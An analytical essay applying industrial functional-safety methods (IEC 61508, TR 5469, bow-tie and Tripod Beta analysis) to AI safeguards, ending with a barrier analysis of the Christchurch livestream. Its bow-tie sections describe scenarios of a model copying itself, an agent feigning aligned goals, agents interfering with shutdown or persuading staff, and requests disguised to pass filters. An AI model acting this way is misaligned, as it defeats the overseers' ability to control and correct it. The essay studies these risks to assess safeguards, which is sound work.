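An oil company that wants to put a learned detector in its emergency shutdown system has to show that the detector meets the safety rules. Regulators and standards bodies for oil, nuclear power and industrial control have begun to explain what that requires. These bodies have long experience of deciding which safeguards deserve credit, though none of them regulates chatbots.

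### Norway: the same rules for AI

Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, has no separate rules for AI. In May 2025 it sent oil and gas companies a letter, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)*, explaining how the existing regulations apply. Where AI is part of a barrier function, "the same requirements regarding reliability, availability, functionality, integrity, robustness and independence will apply".

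Being hard to test therefore doesn't excuse a machine-learning gas detector from the requirements. The company also has to qualify it as new technology before using it, with tests that cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation. Covering accidents may be the hardest condition to meet, because plants have little accident data. A company could simulate accidents, but would then have to show that the simulations were realistic. The company must also document the system's data, training and testing, and let Havtil see the documents.

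Havtil says the precautionary principle must apply because so little is known about AI in safety-related systems. According to *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, an interview in Havtil's journal, nobody has yet reported an AI incident to Havtil. This is weak evidence of safety, since there are no criteria for reporting one.

Lootz and colleagues quote the chief executive of a large operating company who wants AI to watch over safety barriers because one agent could handle thousands of barrier logics that programmers now write separately. An agent that only watched the barriers could be a degradation control. If it also decided when they act, one fault in the agent could disable thousands of barriers, which would be hard to reconcile with Havtil's independence requirement.

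### Why IEC 61508 is hard for a classifier to meet

Havtil commissioned a survey of AI risks from DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies industrial equipment. In *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) expect oil companies to adopt AI quickly for advice, and later for control, but not to use it in safety functions soon. Safety functions in this industry have fairly simple logic, so the extra complexity of AI is hard to justify. The burden of proof is also heavy, mainly because of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software.

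IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts on demand, SIL 1 corresponds to a risk reduction factor between 10 and 100, and each higher level raises that range tenfold. The chat service's input classifier has a factor of 20, which would place it in SIL 1 if that were the only criterion.

Engineers calculate the probability of failure on demand from random hardware faults only, because they have no agreed way to calculate how often software will fail dangerously. The standard instead prescribes how they must specify, design, write and test the software. If they follow these rules, they may treat its chance of failure as negligible compared with that of the hardware. Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification is open to criticism.

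For a classifier, the simplification would be wrong. Its servers may rarely fail, but it misses 5% of prohibited messages even when the software runs as intended. Its developers can measure this rate, which most software engineers can't do for hidden faults in their code, but the measurement doesn't replace the development process that IEC 61508 requires.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults in a running system. It marks the technique "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and gives no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Engineers may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it and the safety assessor agrees. The entry concerns fault correction, so it has little bearing on a filter that detects harmful text.

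Markussen and colleagues can imagine AI being added, in the longer term, as a second trigger for safety functions that only a person can trigger today. The person could still act if the AI missed something, so the company would not have to rely on the AI alone. This would be less safe than it looks if the person began to wait for the AI before acting.

### Usage levels and technology classes

In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report usually called TR 5469. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for designing safety functions. A technical report gives guidance, so a company can't be certified against it.

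TR 5469 classifies each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which describes how directly the AI can affect safety. The examples in the last column apply the levels to the chat service and are not from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | Blocking classifier |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | Software that checks the classifier for faults |
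| B1 and B2 | Used only in development, for a function that does (B1) or does not (B2) decide automatically | AI tool that helps write the blocking code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Chat model that sends answers to the output classifier |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough not to affect it | Tool that translates the website's menus |

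The technology class describes how well engineers can justify the AI itself. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that would show the necessary properties. They know of no adequate methods for Class III.

A content classifier's class probably depends on the threat. A company can use a large random sample to estimate the miss rate for users who ask once in plain words, which is a reasonable argument for Class II. But nobody has a method that reliably limits the miss rate for attackers who keep adapting, so against them the same classifier looks more like Class III.

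ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, which will contain requirements and keeps the old title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute DIN's page on the project, Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI, and engineers should apply it together with existing safety standards. Part 3, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

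In the meantime, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, has published guidance called *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The IET wrote that there was still no general agreement on what would be enough to assure the safety of AI, and it warns that following its guidance may not satisfy the law.

### A simple limiter around a learned system

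The IET expects that in many cases "a deterministic rule-based protective layer will be required" to keep an AI component within safe limits. A deterministic layer always produces the same output from the same input. In *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the consultancy Adelard recommends a similar design, in which a simple monitor checks whether the complex system is getting close to an unsafe state and steps in if it is. Engineers already use such monitors in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

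Suppose a learned controller decides how fast to fill a gasoline tank, and a separate float switch stops the flow at a fixed height. Engineers don't have to understand the controller to verify the switch. They need to know only how fast the pump can fill the tank and how long the flow takes to stop:

highest safe trip point = height of the rim − (fastest possible rise × time to stop the flow)

If the level can't rise faster than 2 cm a minute and stopping takes three minutes, the switch must act at least 6 cm below the rim, plus a margin for measurement error. This holds whatever the controller does, because the pump has a maximum speed. Only the float switch can be credited as a barrier.

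The argument works because one measurable quantity, the level, separates safe from unsafe. Markussen and colleagues make this an explicit condition. A company can argue that AI in a control system does not harm safety if the quantities the safety function measures are sufficient to describe the safe operating range.

The limiter also needs a safe state to switch to. Stopping the flow makes the tank safe, but some drilling rigs hold their position with computer-controlled thrusters and would drift if these were switched off. Such a rig needs a second, independent control system. The limiter must be separate from the AI as well. Markussen and colleagues point out that a manual override is not an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI.

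The IET warns that a learned controller can still increase the risk by causing more frequent demands on the limiter. If the float switch fails once in 100 demands and a demand comes every ten years, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If the controller fills the tank closer to the limit and causes a demand every year, the tank overflows about once in 100 years, even though the switch is just as reliable.

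### What the nuclear studies would accept

Adelard's second study for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is, like the first, advice to the regulator and not ONR policy. It concludes that nobody can yet show that AI components are as reliable as conventional equipment has to be. A nuclear operator therefore has to justify the whole system in one or more of three ways.

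The operator can show that the system tolerates any failure of the AI. For example, a physical stop might keep a valve from opening far enough to exceed a safe flow, whatever the AI commands. Adelard observes that a random number generator could pass this test too, so the operator must also show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

The operator can instead show that other parts of the system catch the AI's failures. A monitor might check the AI's inputs, internal state or outputs. Image and text inputs are harder to check than temperatures, because no simple limit defines an acceptable photograph. Monitoring the internal state often means relying on the AI's own confidence value, such as a classifier's score of 0.8. Adelard warns against treating that value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.

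The third way is to argue that the AI removes more risk than it adds. A robot that sometimes makes mistakes might still be justified if it keeps workers out of a radioactive building. This argument seems the most promising for a content classifier, since a chat service with a mediocre filter is usually safer than one with none. But it only justifies installing the classifier, and doesn't support claiming a particular risk reduction factor for it.

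ONR's 2021 study is more open to giving learned components numerical credit. If five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, their majority verdict is right 99.1% of the time. The study requires evidence that the sensors fail independently, and its video-tracking data show that failures can be correlated. The most accurate of four tracking programs missed 24% of the individual sightings of people and objects, and it consistently missed 22% of the people and objects themselves. If its misses had been independent from one frame to the next, it would have lost very few people or objects for long. Because they were not, checking more frames added little protection.

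### Does "prohibited instructions" have a safe range?

A limiter for the chat service would need a measurable boundary between safe and prohibited answers, like the maximum level of gasoline in a tank. No instrument measures how much an answer would help someone build a weapon. Software can count words or look for the names of certain chemicals, but a dangerous answer can be short and use code names. A rule that blocks every answer containing a listed name is easy to verify, but it would also block a history essay about a gas attack.

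Adelard explains that this problem is so common because companies tend to use AI for tasks they cannot fully specify. If a simple rule gave the right answer, they would program the rule. The chat company uses a classifier because it has no such rule. The classifier can limit the chat model, but it is also a learned component, and its boundary is a learned estimate.

Adelard accepts that some AI may be so complex that only another AI can monitor it. A company can still build such a monitor, but it can't justify credit for it the way it would for a float switch and has to rely on measured miss rates instead.

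The company could create a safe range by giving up open-ended answers. Suppose the chat model may only choose from a list of 500 answers that people have approved, and fixed code withholds anything that doesn't exactly match one of them. At two minutes per answer, reviewers could check the list in about 17 hours. No request could then produce weapon instructions unless the reviewers had mistakenly approved an answer containing them. This might suit a bank's help page, but a student could not use it to get feedback on an essay. Adelard describes the same trade-off, in which tighter limits make an AI system easier to monitor but less useful.

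Actions are often easier to limit than text. If a company lets an AI agent make payments, fixed code can reject any payment above £100, however persuasive the agent's reasons. The company would also need to limit the daily total, or the agent could make a thousand payments of £99.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases that cover containment and monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and offshore companies have long written them.

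Containment, or restricting what an AI system can reach or do, suits the limiter argument. A developer can list the network addresses that an agent may contact, block all others with fixed code, and test the block without understanding the agent. The list must be right and the agent must not be able to change the code, but engineers know how to check both.

Monitoring an AI system for misbehaviour is harder to justify than containing it, because "misbehaviour", like "prohibited instructions", has no measurable boundary. A new model can also be harder to monitor than the last one, as Astra is, so a safety case for monitoring would need miss rates measured on the current model, including on attempts to evade the monitor. Monitoring should be justified separately from containment, so that a strong argument for containment doesn't hide a weak one for monitoring.

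It also matters who sets the standard. The companies Havtil regulates have to meet requirements the regulator has already set. A developer that wrote and approved its own safety case could choose both the evidence and how much was enough. British nuclear operators also write their own safety cases, but ONR assesses them and can refuse permission to operate.

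## Which barriers published bow-ties of AI systems credit and omit

The safety cases that OpenAI called for would have to name the barriers that keep an AI system under control, and a bow-tie is a convenient way to list them. However, researchers seem to have published only a handful of bow-ties of generative AI, and most of these are a paragraph of text or a table row rather than a full diagram.

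### A model that copies itself

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. They recommend bow-tie analysis because it is simple enough to try out quickly. They print diagrams only of a factory example and a blank template, but describe two AI bow-ties in words.

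In one bow-tie, the top event is a model copying itself during or just after training. The threats are that the model has access to the training software or to spare hardware, or that it persuades somebody to give it access. The prevention barriers restrict access, for example with an air gap (no network connection) or a rule that several people must approve access. The consequences are that the off switch does not stop the copies, that nobody knows whether all the copies have been found, or that nobody notices the copying. The mitigation barriers are access controls again, software that detects copies, and an incident response plan.

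Access controls appear on both sides of the bow-tie, so an analyst could easily count them twice. If the model got out because somebody had misconfigured them, the same mistake might let the copies spread further. Separate controls on the training machines and on the company's other servers would better justify separate credit. "Nobody notices" is also an odd consequence, since it describes a failure of the software that detects copies.

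### Users who get around a rate limit

Koessler and Schuett's other example concerns an API, the connection through which customers' programs use a model. The top event is that users bypass its safeguards, such as a limit on how many requests each user can make. They might open several accounts, steal other users' access keys or use one key on many devices. The prevention barriers are authentication, limits per internet address and limits on the number of devices per key. One consequence is that users train their own models on the answers they collect. Automated alerts, human review and account suspension are meant to reduce this harm.

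The top event here is the failure of a barrier. The company wants to control the model's answers, so a better top event might be that somebody collects enough of them to train a copy. The rate limit would then be one of the barriers. If a copy takes a million answers and the limit is 10,000 a day per account, one account needs 100 days, but 100 people working together need only one. The original diagram leaves this case out because none of them has bypassed the limit.

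### Information about bioweapons

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for people who write safety standards for general-purpose AI. The top event in its short entry on bow-tie analysis is an AI providing information on how to create bioweapons. The causes are dangerous training data and a lack of fine-tuning, which is further training that can teach a model to refuse requests. The prevention barriers are filtering the training data and red teaming. The mitigation barriers are know-your-customer checks, which verify customers' identities, and censoring the model's output.

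Under the CCPS rules, a lack of fine-tuning is a missing barrier, not a threat. The example omits the most obvious threat, a user who asks for the information. Without that user on the diagram, the purpose of the know-your-customer checks is unclear.

### Loss of control over an agent

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes a bow-tie as one row in a table of risk analysis techniques. The top event is that people lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. This could happen because the agent develops unexpected abilities, improves itself rapidly or only pretends to share its developers' goals. The prevention barriers are red teaming, limits on computing power and interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model. If control is lost, the agent may pursue its own goals and acquire resources,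 with catastrophic effects worldwide. The mitigation barriers are internationally coordinated shutdown protocols, human oversight and a prepared incident response.

Human oversight is a questionable barrier after people have lost effective control, because the top event may have disabled it, much as a power cut disables a backup pump on the same supply. An analyst could still credit it if the overseers were different people with their own means of stopping the agent, but the row lists no such overseers.

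### An earlier sketch from 2022

Koessler and Schuett mention an earlier bow-tie, from 2022, about the deployment of a harmful AI system. The hazard is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The threats are how hard it pursues those goals and how much influence it has over the world.

The prevention barriers include designs that settle for a good enough result, limits on computing power, isolation from the outside world, tests for power-seeking, penalties for large side effects, and a decision not to deploy. The mitigation barriers are an off switch, a system that accepts correction, and a rule that AI systems must identify themselves as AI.

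Unusually, this sketch explains how most of its barriers could fail. For example, people might let an isolated system out, and managers may find it hard to cancel a launch after months of work. These are informal degradation factors. The sketch also notes that tests for power-seeking identify dangerous behaviour but don't stop it.

### Why there are so few

Some publications list countermeasures without drawing a bow-tie. *Generative AI Models* (2024) has a table that matches risks with 20 countermeasures. A cross in the table means that a countermeasure lowers either the likelihood of a risk or the damage it does, so the reader can't tell which side of a bow-tie the countermeasure belongs on.

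Developers may also have better diagrams that they keep private. Koessler and Schuett warn that some bow-ties would need strong protection because attackers could use them to find weaknesses in the safeguards.

### Bow-ties by developers of AI agents

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 IBM developers to fill in bow-ties for their own products. The developers came from different product teams, and all had worked on the risks of AI agents. In online interviews of about an hour, each developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce as the centre of the diagram, then added causes and preventive controls, followed by consequences and protective controls.

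Fifteen developers described making the agent more predictable with fixed workflows, responses or output formats. Fourteen checked the agent's actions or results, often with another language model. Eleven filtered the data going into or out of the agent, nine restricted access to data and tools based on permissions, and eight limited which tools the agent could use and how. Seven required users to approve or revise the agent's actions, and three stopped tasks that ran for too long.

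Many of these controls are closer to the CCPS idea of a barrier than anything in Touzet and colleagues' row. One developer's agent has to ask for confirmation before it runs a function that deletes a policy. If the software enforces this, the agent can't delete the policy without approval. Other developers wrote rules into the agent's prompt, and those rules are symbolic barriers. One of these developers said that such constraints "are not really constraints", recognizing the difference between the two kinds of control.

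Seventeen of the 35 developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many were language models too, and one developer said that adding them meant "introducing another point of failure". Thirteen said that mature controls did not exist yet. Ten had trouble assessing the risks, including the developer of a legal agent who saw almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Without correct answers to compare against, a team can't measure a miss rate. Another developer had added a disclaimer about possible errors and called it "just giving up".

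Twenty-two developers mentioned the extra engineering work that controls require, and 12 said that controls could make the agent less useful. Fifteen felt limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside their own role, which could leave nobody maintaining a barrier shown on the diagram.

The numbers show how many developers mentioned each control, not how well it worked. Lee and colleagues recruited developers with experience of reducing risks, all from one company, so other developers might well name fewer controls.

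### Testing the named barriers

The table below applies the three CCPS criteria and availability to the main measures in these bow-ties. The published descriptions are brief, so the entries are judgements about a typical version of each measure.

| Measure | Effective | Available | Auditable | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap or isolation | Yes, against copying over a network | Until somebody connects the machine | By inspection | Unless the model can persuade staff to connect it |
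| Approval of access by several people | Yes, if software enforces it | Whenever the software is running | Log of approvals | Weak if one argument persuades them all |
| Authentication, address limits and device limits | Partly; users can open new accounts | If every request goes through them | Test requests | Partly; a set of false accounts may defeat several |
| Alerts, review and suspension | Only as a group | Depends on staffing | Test accounts | Not from each other |
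| Filtered training data | Partly; users may supply what is missing | Always, once the model is trained | Tests of the model's knowledge | Yes, unless later filters use the same list of topics |
| Know-your-customer checks | Partly; approved customers can misuse the model | If they cover every route to the model | Test applications | Mostly; wording a request differently doesn't help |
| Output filter | Partly; it misses some answers | If it covers all traffic and fails closed | Seeded answers | Weak if the same disguise fools the model and the filter |
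| Limits on computing power | Unclear; nobody knows a safe limit | While somebody enforces them | Usage records | If the agent can't change them |
| Milder goals or acceptance of correction | Unproven | Unclear | No accepted test | No; they are part of the model they restrain |
| Decision not to deploy | Yes, for harm that requires deployment | Only before deployment | Written release criteria | Weak if the people deciding need the launch |
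| Human oversight | Only with time and power to act | Perhaps not after loss of control | Drills | Not from that top event |
| Off switch or shutdown protocol | Only if somebody detects the problem and decides to act | Unknown | Drills | Weak if the agent can interfere or has copies elsewhere |
| User approval of an agent's actions | Yes, for the actions it covers | If software enforces it | Test actions | Weak if the agent's explanation misleads the user |
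| Fixed workflows and tool limits | Yes, for actions they rule out | Always, if written in code | Test actions | Yes, if written in code |
| Second model that checks the agent | Partly | If every action waits for it | Seeded errors | Weak if the models are similar |
| Time limit on a task | Yes, for runaway tasks | Always, if written in code | Easy to test | Yes |
| Red teaming, interpretability, detection of copies, tests for power-seeking | No; they only find problems | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
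| Response plans, disclaimers and AI self-identification | No; somebody else has to act | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Narrow measures in fixed code do best. A time limit will stop an agent that repeats the same step for hours, but not one that deletes a folder in its first second.

### Red teaming and interpretability as barriers

Gipiškis et al. and Touzet et al. both list red teaming as a prevention barrier, though it is at most a degradation control. A company could turn it into part of a barrier by making release conditional on it.

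The bow-tie should show a release gate, with red teaming as its detector, if the red team detects problems, a written rule defines which problems are serious enough to block release, and software prevents anyone from publishing the model until it passes. The gate would still miss whatever the red team missed, and it would not address problems that arose after launch.

Interpretability tools can also be detectors. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 classifier system is an example, because other software acts on its score. When a researcher uses similar tools to write a report, the report doesn't stop anything by itself. Touzet and colleagues themselves say that interpretability results are currently limited, and it would be useful to show this on the bow-tie as a degradation factor next to the tools.

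### Output filters on the consequence side

Gipiškis and colleagues place output censoring to the right of the top event, in which the AI "provides" the information. This placement is correct if "provides" means writing the answer, because a filter can still withhold the answer from the user. If the top event is delivery to the user, as on the chat service, the filter belongs on the left.

The choice of top event doesn't change the risk, but it changes how often the top event happens. If the chat service's model answers 25 prohibited requests a day and the output classifier misses 5% of those answers, the top event happens 25 times a day when it includes every such answer and an average of 1.25 times a day when it includes only those the classifier misses. A manager who sees 25 top events a day may soon stop treating them as a loss of control.

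A better argument for putting a filter on the right side of the bow-tie, even when the top event is delivery of a harmful answer, is that making a weapon takes many steps. The filter might still stop later answers after the first one gets out. But wording that got past the filter once will probably work again, so the same filter shouldn't get credit on both sides.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) raise another problem for filters meant to limit harm. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, they argue that guardrails based on classifying outputs are brittle in new situations and offer no way to recover after they flag something. The system usually just refuses to act, which can be unsafe. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

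Pandya and colleagues propose a guardrail that replaces risky actions with safe ones, so they have a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of the alternative. But any mitigation barrier has this problem, because blocking the next action does not undo the last one. Some of the IBM developers made their agents' actions reversible for this reason, although others said that this was not always possible.

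### Missing degradation factors and performance

Koessler and Schuett explain that "more sophisticated versions" of a bow-tie include conditions that weaken the controls, but their two AI examples omit these conditions, as do the examples from Gipiškis and colleagues and from Touzet and colleagues.

Material missing from a bow-tie sometimes appears elsewhere in the same paper. In the next row of their table, Touzet and colleagues illustrate system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding unsafe interactions between the parts of a system. In their example, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, and the human override comes too late. In a bow-tie, disguised wording would be a degradation factor for the filter, and delay would be one for the human override.

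None of these bow-ties gives the expected performance of a barrier, such as a miss rate or a response time. *ReSonAte* (2021) shows that a bow-tie of an autonomous system can include such figures. It describes a method for estimating the risk of a running system, using the example of an autonomous vehicle and an obstruction in the road. The bow-tie needs expected rates for the threats and success probabilities for the barriers, and both can depend on current conditions.

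Suppose a vehicle's obstacle detector fails 1% of the time in dry weather and 10% of the time in heavy rain, and that it rains heavily for a tenth of the driving time. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, which understates the 10% rate that applies in heavy rain.

Numbers like these are much harder to find for a powerful agent that escapes control. Touzet and colleagues suggest using expert estimates carefully, because there is little historical data on AI risks and realistic tests are difficult. An analyst could also write "unknown" beside a barrier, which would at least show readers that nobody has measured it.

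### In defence of the sketches

It may be unfair to judge these bow-ties by rules for chemical plants. None of them claims a risk reduction factor, and even a full CCPS bow-tie is qualitative. Koessler and Schuett wanted to introduce AI companies to the method, and they warn that the techniques in their review are not enough for catastrophic risks. Gipiškis and colleagues say their catalogue describes measures without recommending when to use them. Lee and colleagues used the bow-tie to get developers talking about their controls.

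Mapping how harm could happen is also useful before anyone has quantified the risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the steps from a hazard to its harm and states that its aim is to map these pathways, not to quantify the risk.

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Koessler and Schuett use "control" for any mechanism meant to make an undesired event less likely or less harmful. Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk management measure as something that lowers risk alone or in combination with other measures, and include measures that only identify risks. Red teaming easily meets both definitions. But in their bow-tie example, Gipiškis and colleagues call it a "preventive barrier", which a process engineer would take to mean something that can stop the event on its own.

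This defence is a better excuse for missing numbers than for misplaced barriers. A sketch without miss rates can still help a team notice that it has no barriers on the right-hand side of the bow-tie. But a sketch that shows red teaming as a barrier may lead the team to believe a line is protected when it is only being tested.

Sketches can also end up in documents that people rely on. Gipiškis and colleagues put their catalogue in the public domain so that standards writers could copy its text. If the bow-tie example went into a standard unchanged, a company could reasonably conclude that a red-team exercise counts as a barrier. Adding a sentence to the entry to explain that somebody has to fix what the red team finds would probably prevent this.

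## The Christchurch livestream: a barrier failure analysis

Published bow-ties of AI systems describe harm that might happen, but an investigator can use the same ideas after an incident by drawing only the path that events took and asking what state each barrier was in.

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on the first mosque live on Facebook. Other people then uploaded copies of the video to Facebook, YouTube and other sites, at times faster than the companies could remove them. Facebook and YouTube publicly explained how their classifiers, reviewers and copy detection had performed. Their accounts are self-reported but detailed enough for a barrier analysis.

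### Four states of a barrier

Tripod Beta is an investigation method that grew out of research Shell funded in the 1980s and 1990s. The investigator breaks the incident into groups of three: something that causes a change, the person or thing it acts on, and the event that results. That event can then set off the next one. For each event, the investigator lists the barriers that could have prevented it and assigns each a state. An overfill trip on a gasoline tank could be in any of these states:

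- missing, if good practice called for a trip but the company never installed one
- failed, if the tank had a trip but it stuck
- inadequate, if the trip worked as designed but closed the valve too slowly
- effective, if the trip stopped the flow in time

The investigator then asks why each barrier failed. The immediate cause might be a technician who set the switch wrongly. A precondition, such as confusing instructions, made that mistake more likely. An underlying cause in the company's management allowed those instructions to stay in use. Tripod Beta makes recommendations only about barriers and underlying causes, because punishing one technician does not stop the next from making the same mistake.

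Barrier Failure Analysis is similar to Tripod but more general, since it does not require the investigator to accept Tripod's theory that barriers fail because of something people did or neglected to do. The investigator draws the events in order, places the barriers between them and traces a chain of causes behind each barrier that failed.

### The timeline

New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry established the times of the attack. The last row of the table gives Facebook's figure for the first user report.

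| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.28 pm | The attacker announces the livestream on 8chan, a message board popular with white supremacists, and links to his Facebook page |
| 1.33 pm | The livestream starts |
| 1.40 pm | He fires the first shots, at Masjid an-Nur |
| 1.41 pm | Police receive the first emergency call from the scene |
| 1.51 pm | The livestream stops while he is driving to the second mosque |
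| About 2.02 pm | Facebook receives the first user report |

Facebook's lawyer Sonderby (2019) wrote in *Update on New Zealand* that the first report came 29 minutes after the video started and 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The broadcast therefore lasted about 17 minutes, which fits the Commission's times if they are rounded to the minute. People viewed the video fewer than 200 times while it was live, and about 4,000 times in all before Facebook removed it.

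The first report probably came after the attack was over. Newshub (2023) reported that police arrested the gunman after he had been at large for 19 minutes, or at about 1.59 pm if those minutes are counted from the first shots.

The incident needs two top events because different barriers apply to each. The first is Facebook broadcasting the killings live, and the threat is an attacker with a camera and an account. The second is copies of the video becoming available on Facebook, YouTube and other platforms, and the threat is the many people who uploaded them. The shooting is not a top event because none of these barriers could have prevented it.

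### The barriers against the live broadcast

| Barrier or element | State on 15 March | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who could broadcast | Missing | Users lost access only for breaking rules during a livestream |
| Video classifier | Inadequate | It gave the stream a low score |
| Reports from live viewers | Failed | Nobody reported the stream |
| Human review | Not called on | No flag or report reached a reviewer |

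Strictly speaking, the last three rows are elements of two barriers. One begins with the classifier and the other with a viewer who reports the stream, and both depend on a reviewer's decision. The table lists the three elements separately because each was ineffective for a different reason. Tripod's four states don't quite fit the reviewers, who had no chance to succeed or fail, so the table gives them a label that isn't from Tripod.

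The classifier did not trigger. Writing for Facebook, Rosen (2019) explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that such a system needs many thousands of training examples. The company had them for nudity, terrorist propaganda and other graphic violence, but not for a shooting filmed from the gunman's point of view. The classifier seems better described as "inadequate" than "failed", since the software apparently ran as built. Repairing or adding servers would have made no difference.

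A lower threshold might have caught the stream, but it would also have produced more false alarms. Rosen worried that thousands of livestreamed video games would trigger the same alarm and that reviewers would then miss real attacks among them. Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day. If it had carried two million, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have produced 2,000 false alerts a day for an event that might happen once or twice a year.

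Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes an internal Facebook document from June 2019 that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed. According to the document, the company's systems could detect violations only after five minutes of broadcast. The Royal Commission's timeline shows that the stream ran for about seven minutes before the first shots and about 11 minutes after them. Gizmodo treats the delay as a serious problem because it says the gunman began filming as soon as the violence started, which the timeline doesn't support. Even a system that needed five minutes of violent footage could have flagged the stream with about six minutes left, so the low score seems a better explanation than the delay.

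User reports should have been able to back up the classifier, because a person doesn't need thousands of examples to recognise a shooting. If each of 200 viewers had independently had a 1 in 50 chance of reporting the stream, Facebook would have received at least one report 98% of the time. But the viewers were probably not a random sample of Facebook users, because the attacker had invited readers of 8chan, many of whom were likely to sympathise with him or treat the stream as entertainment. In CCPS terms, the barrier was not independent of the threat, because the attacker had helped to choose the people it relied on.

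Facebook treated reports on live videos as urgent because a quick reviewer might still be able to send help. A report at 1.41 pm would have gone to the front of the queue and might have shortened the broadcast. It would hardly have brought the police sooner, because they received their first call in the same minute.

### The case for a broadcast delay

Television stations sometimes delay live programmes by a few seconds so that a producer can cut them off. Rosen rejected a delay for Facebook Live because there were too many broadcasts and a delay would make user reports arrive later. After an attack in Buffalo in 2022, New York's governor and attorney general asked for a form of delay for livestreams, according to Next TV's *N.Y. Governor, Attorney General Seek New Social Media Restrictions*.

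A delay gives a detector more time, but it is not a barrier by itself. In Christchurch, the classifier had scored the stream low and no viewer had reported it, so with a 30-second delay viewers would have seen the same video 30 seconds later. A delay would be more useful with a classifier that recognised the shooting within those 30 seconds.

Delayed footage can also mislead the people responding to an attack. Newshub reported from the coroner's inquest that police headquarters was watching the Christchurch video on a delay and had reason to believe it was live, although officers had already arrested the gunman. This contributed to a hold-up in taking patients to hospital. Facebook had not added that delay, but a platform that adds one would need to show the real time clearly.

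### Removing the original

Facebook removed the original video within minutes of hearing from the police. The removal stopped further views of the original, but it came too late to prevent copying. Before anyone alerted Facebook, an 8chan user had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, where Facebook could not delete it.

A faster response to the first user report might have prevented some of the 4,000 views. Facebook had recently extended its urgent review to videos that had been live within the past few hours, but only if a user reported them for suicide. The first report on the Christchurch video gave another reason, so Facebook handled it under different procedures.

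This barrier illustrates Tripod's questions. The immediate cause was a rule that left out violence against other people. The precondition was probably the company's focus on suicide prevention, which Rosen mentions as the reason for the rule. It is a question about management why nobody had extended the rule earlier.

### How matching finds copies

Software recognises a known video by its hash, a short string of digits computed from the video. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so companies use hashes that stay similar when two pictures look similar. Suppose each hash has 256 binary digits and the software treats two pictures as a match if fewer than 30 digits differ. A slightly smaller copy might differ in 10 digits and match, while a phone recording of a television screen might differ in 60 and go undetected. Raising the limit to 70 would catch the phone recording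 but also match more unrelated videos.

Matching needs a known copy, so it could not have stopped the live broadcast. Once Facebook had hashed the original, its software could block similar uploads. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload and removed about 300,000 after users had posted them.

People defeated the matching, some unintentionally, by editing the video. Rosen describes one group that kept uploading altered versions to avoid detection. Others filmed their screens, recorded television reports or cut the video into new formats for their own websites. Facebook found over 800 visually distinct versions. Official propaganda from groups such as Islamic State had been easier to block because few people outside a core of followers re-edited it and mainstream media did not rebroadcast it.

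Facebook also began to match soundtracks. This was a good second detector because filming a screen changes the picture much more than the sound. However, an uploader who knew about the audio matching could defeat it by replacing the soundtrack, so it is not independent of that uploader. To credit audio matching as a separate barrier, an analyst would need to know how many copies it caught that visual matching had missed, and Facebook has not published that number.

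Facebook could remove a video on a match alone, because it had banned the footage even in news reports. YouTube still allowed news coverage, so a matching clip there could be legitimate, and somebody had to check how the uploader had used it.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally flagged a video and sent it to a human reviewer, who decided whether to remove it. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said in KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019) that people uploaded about one copy a second at the worst moments after the attack. If each review took two minutes, that rate would keep 120 reviewers busy. Google had announced plans for up to 10,000 moderators, so the number of reviewers may have mattered less than the waiting time. If each flagged video stayed online for an hour before a reviewer decided,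 one upload a second would leave 3,600 copies online at any moment.

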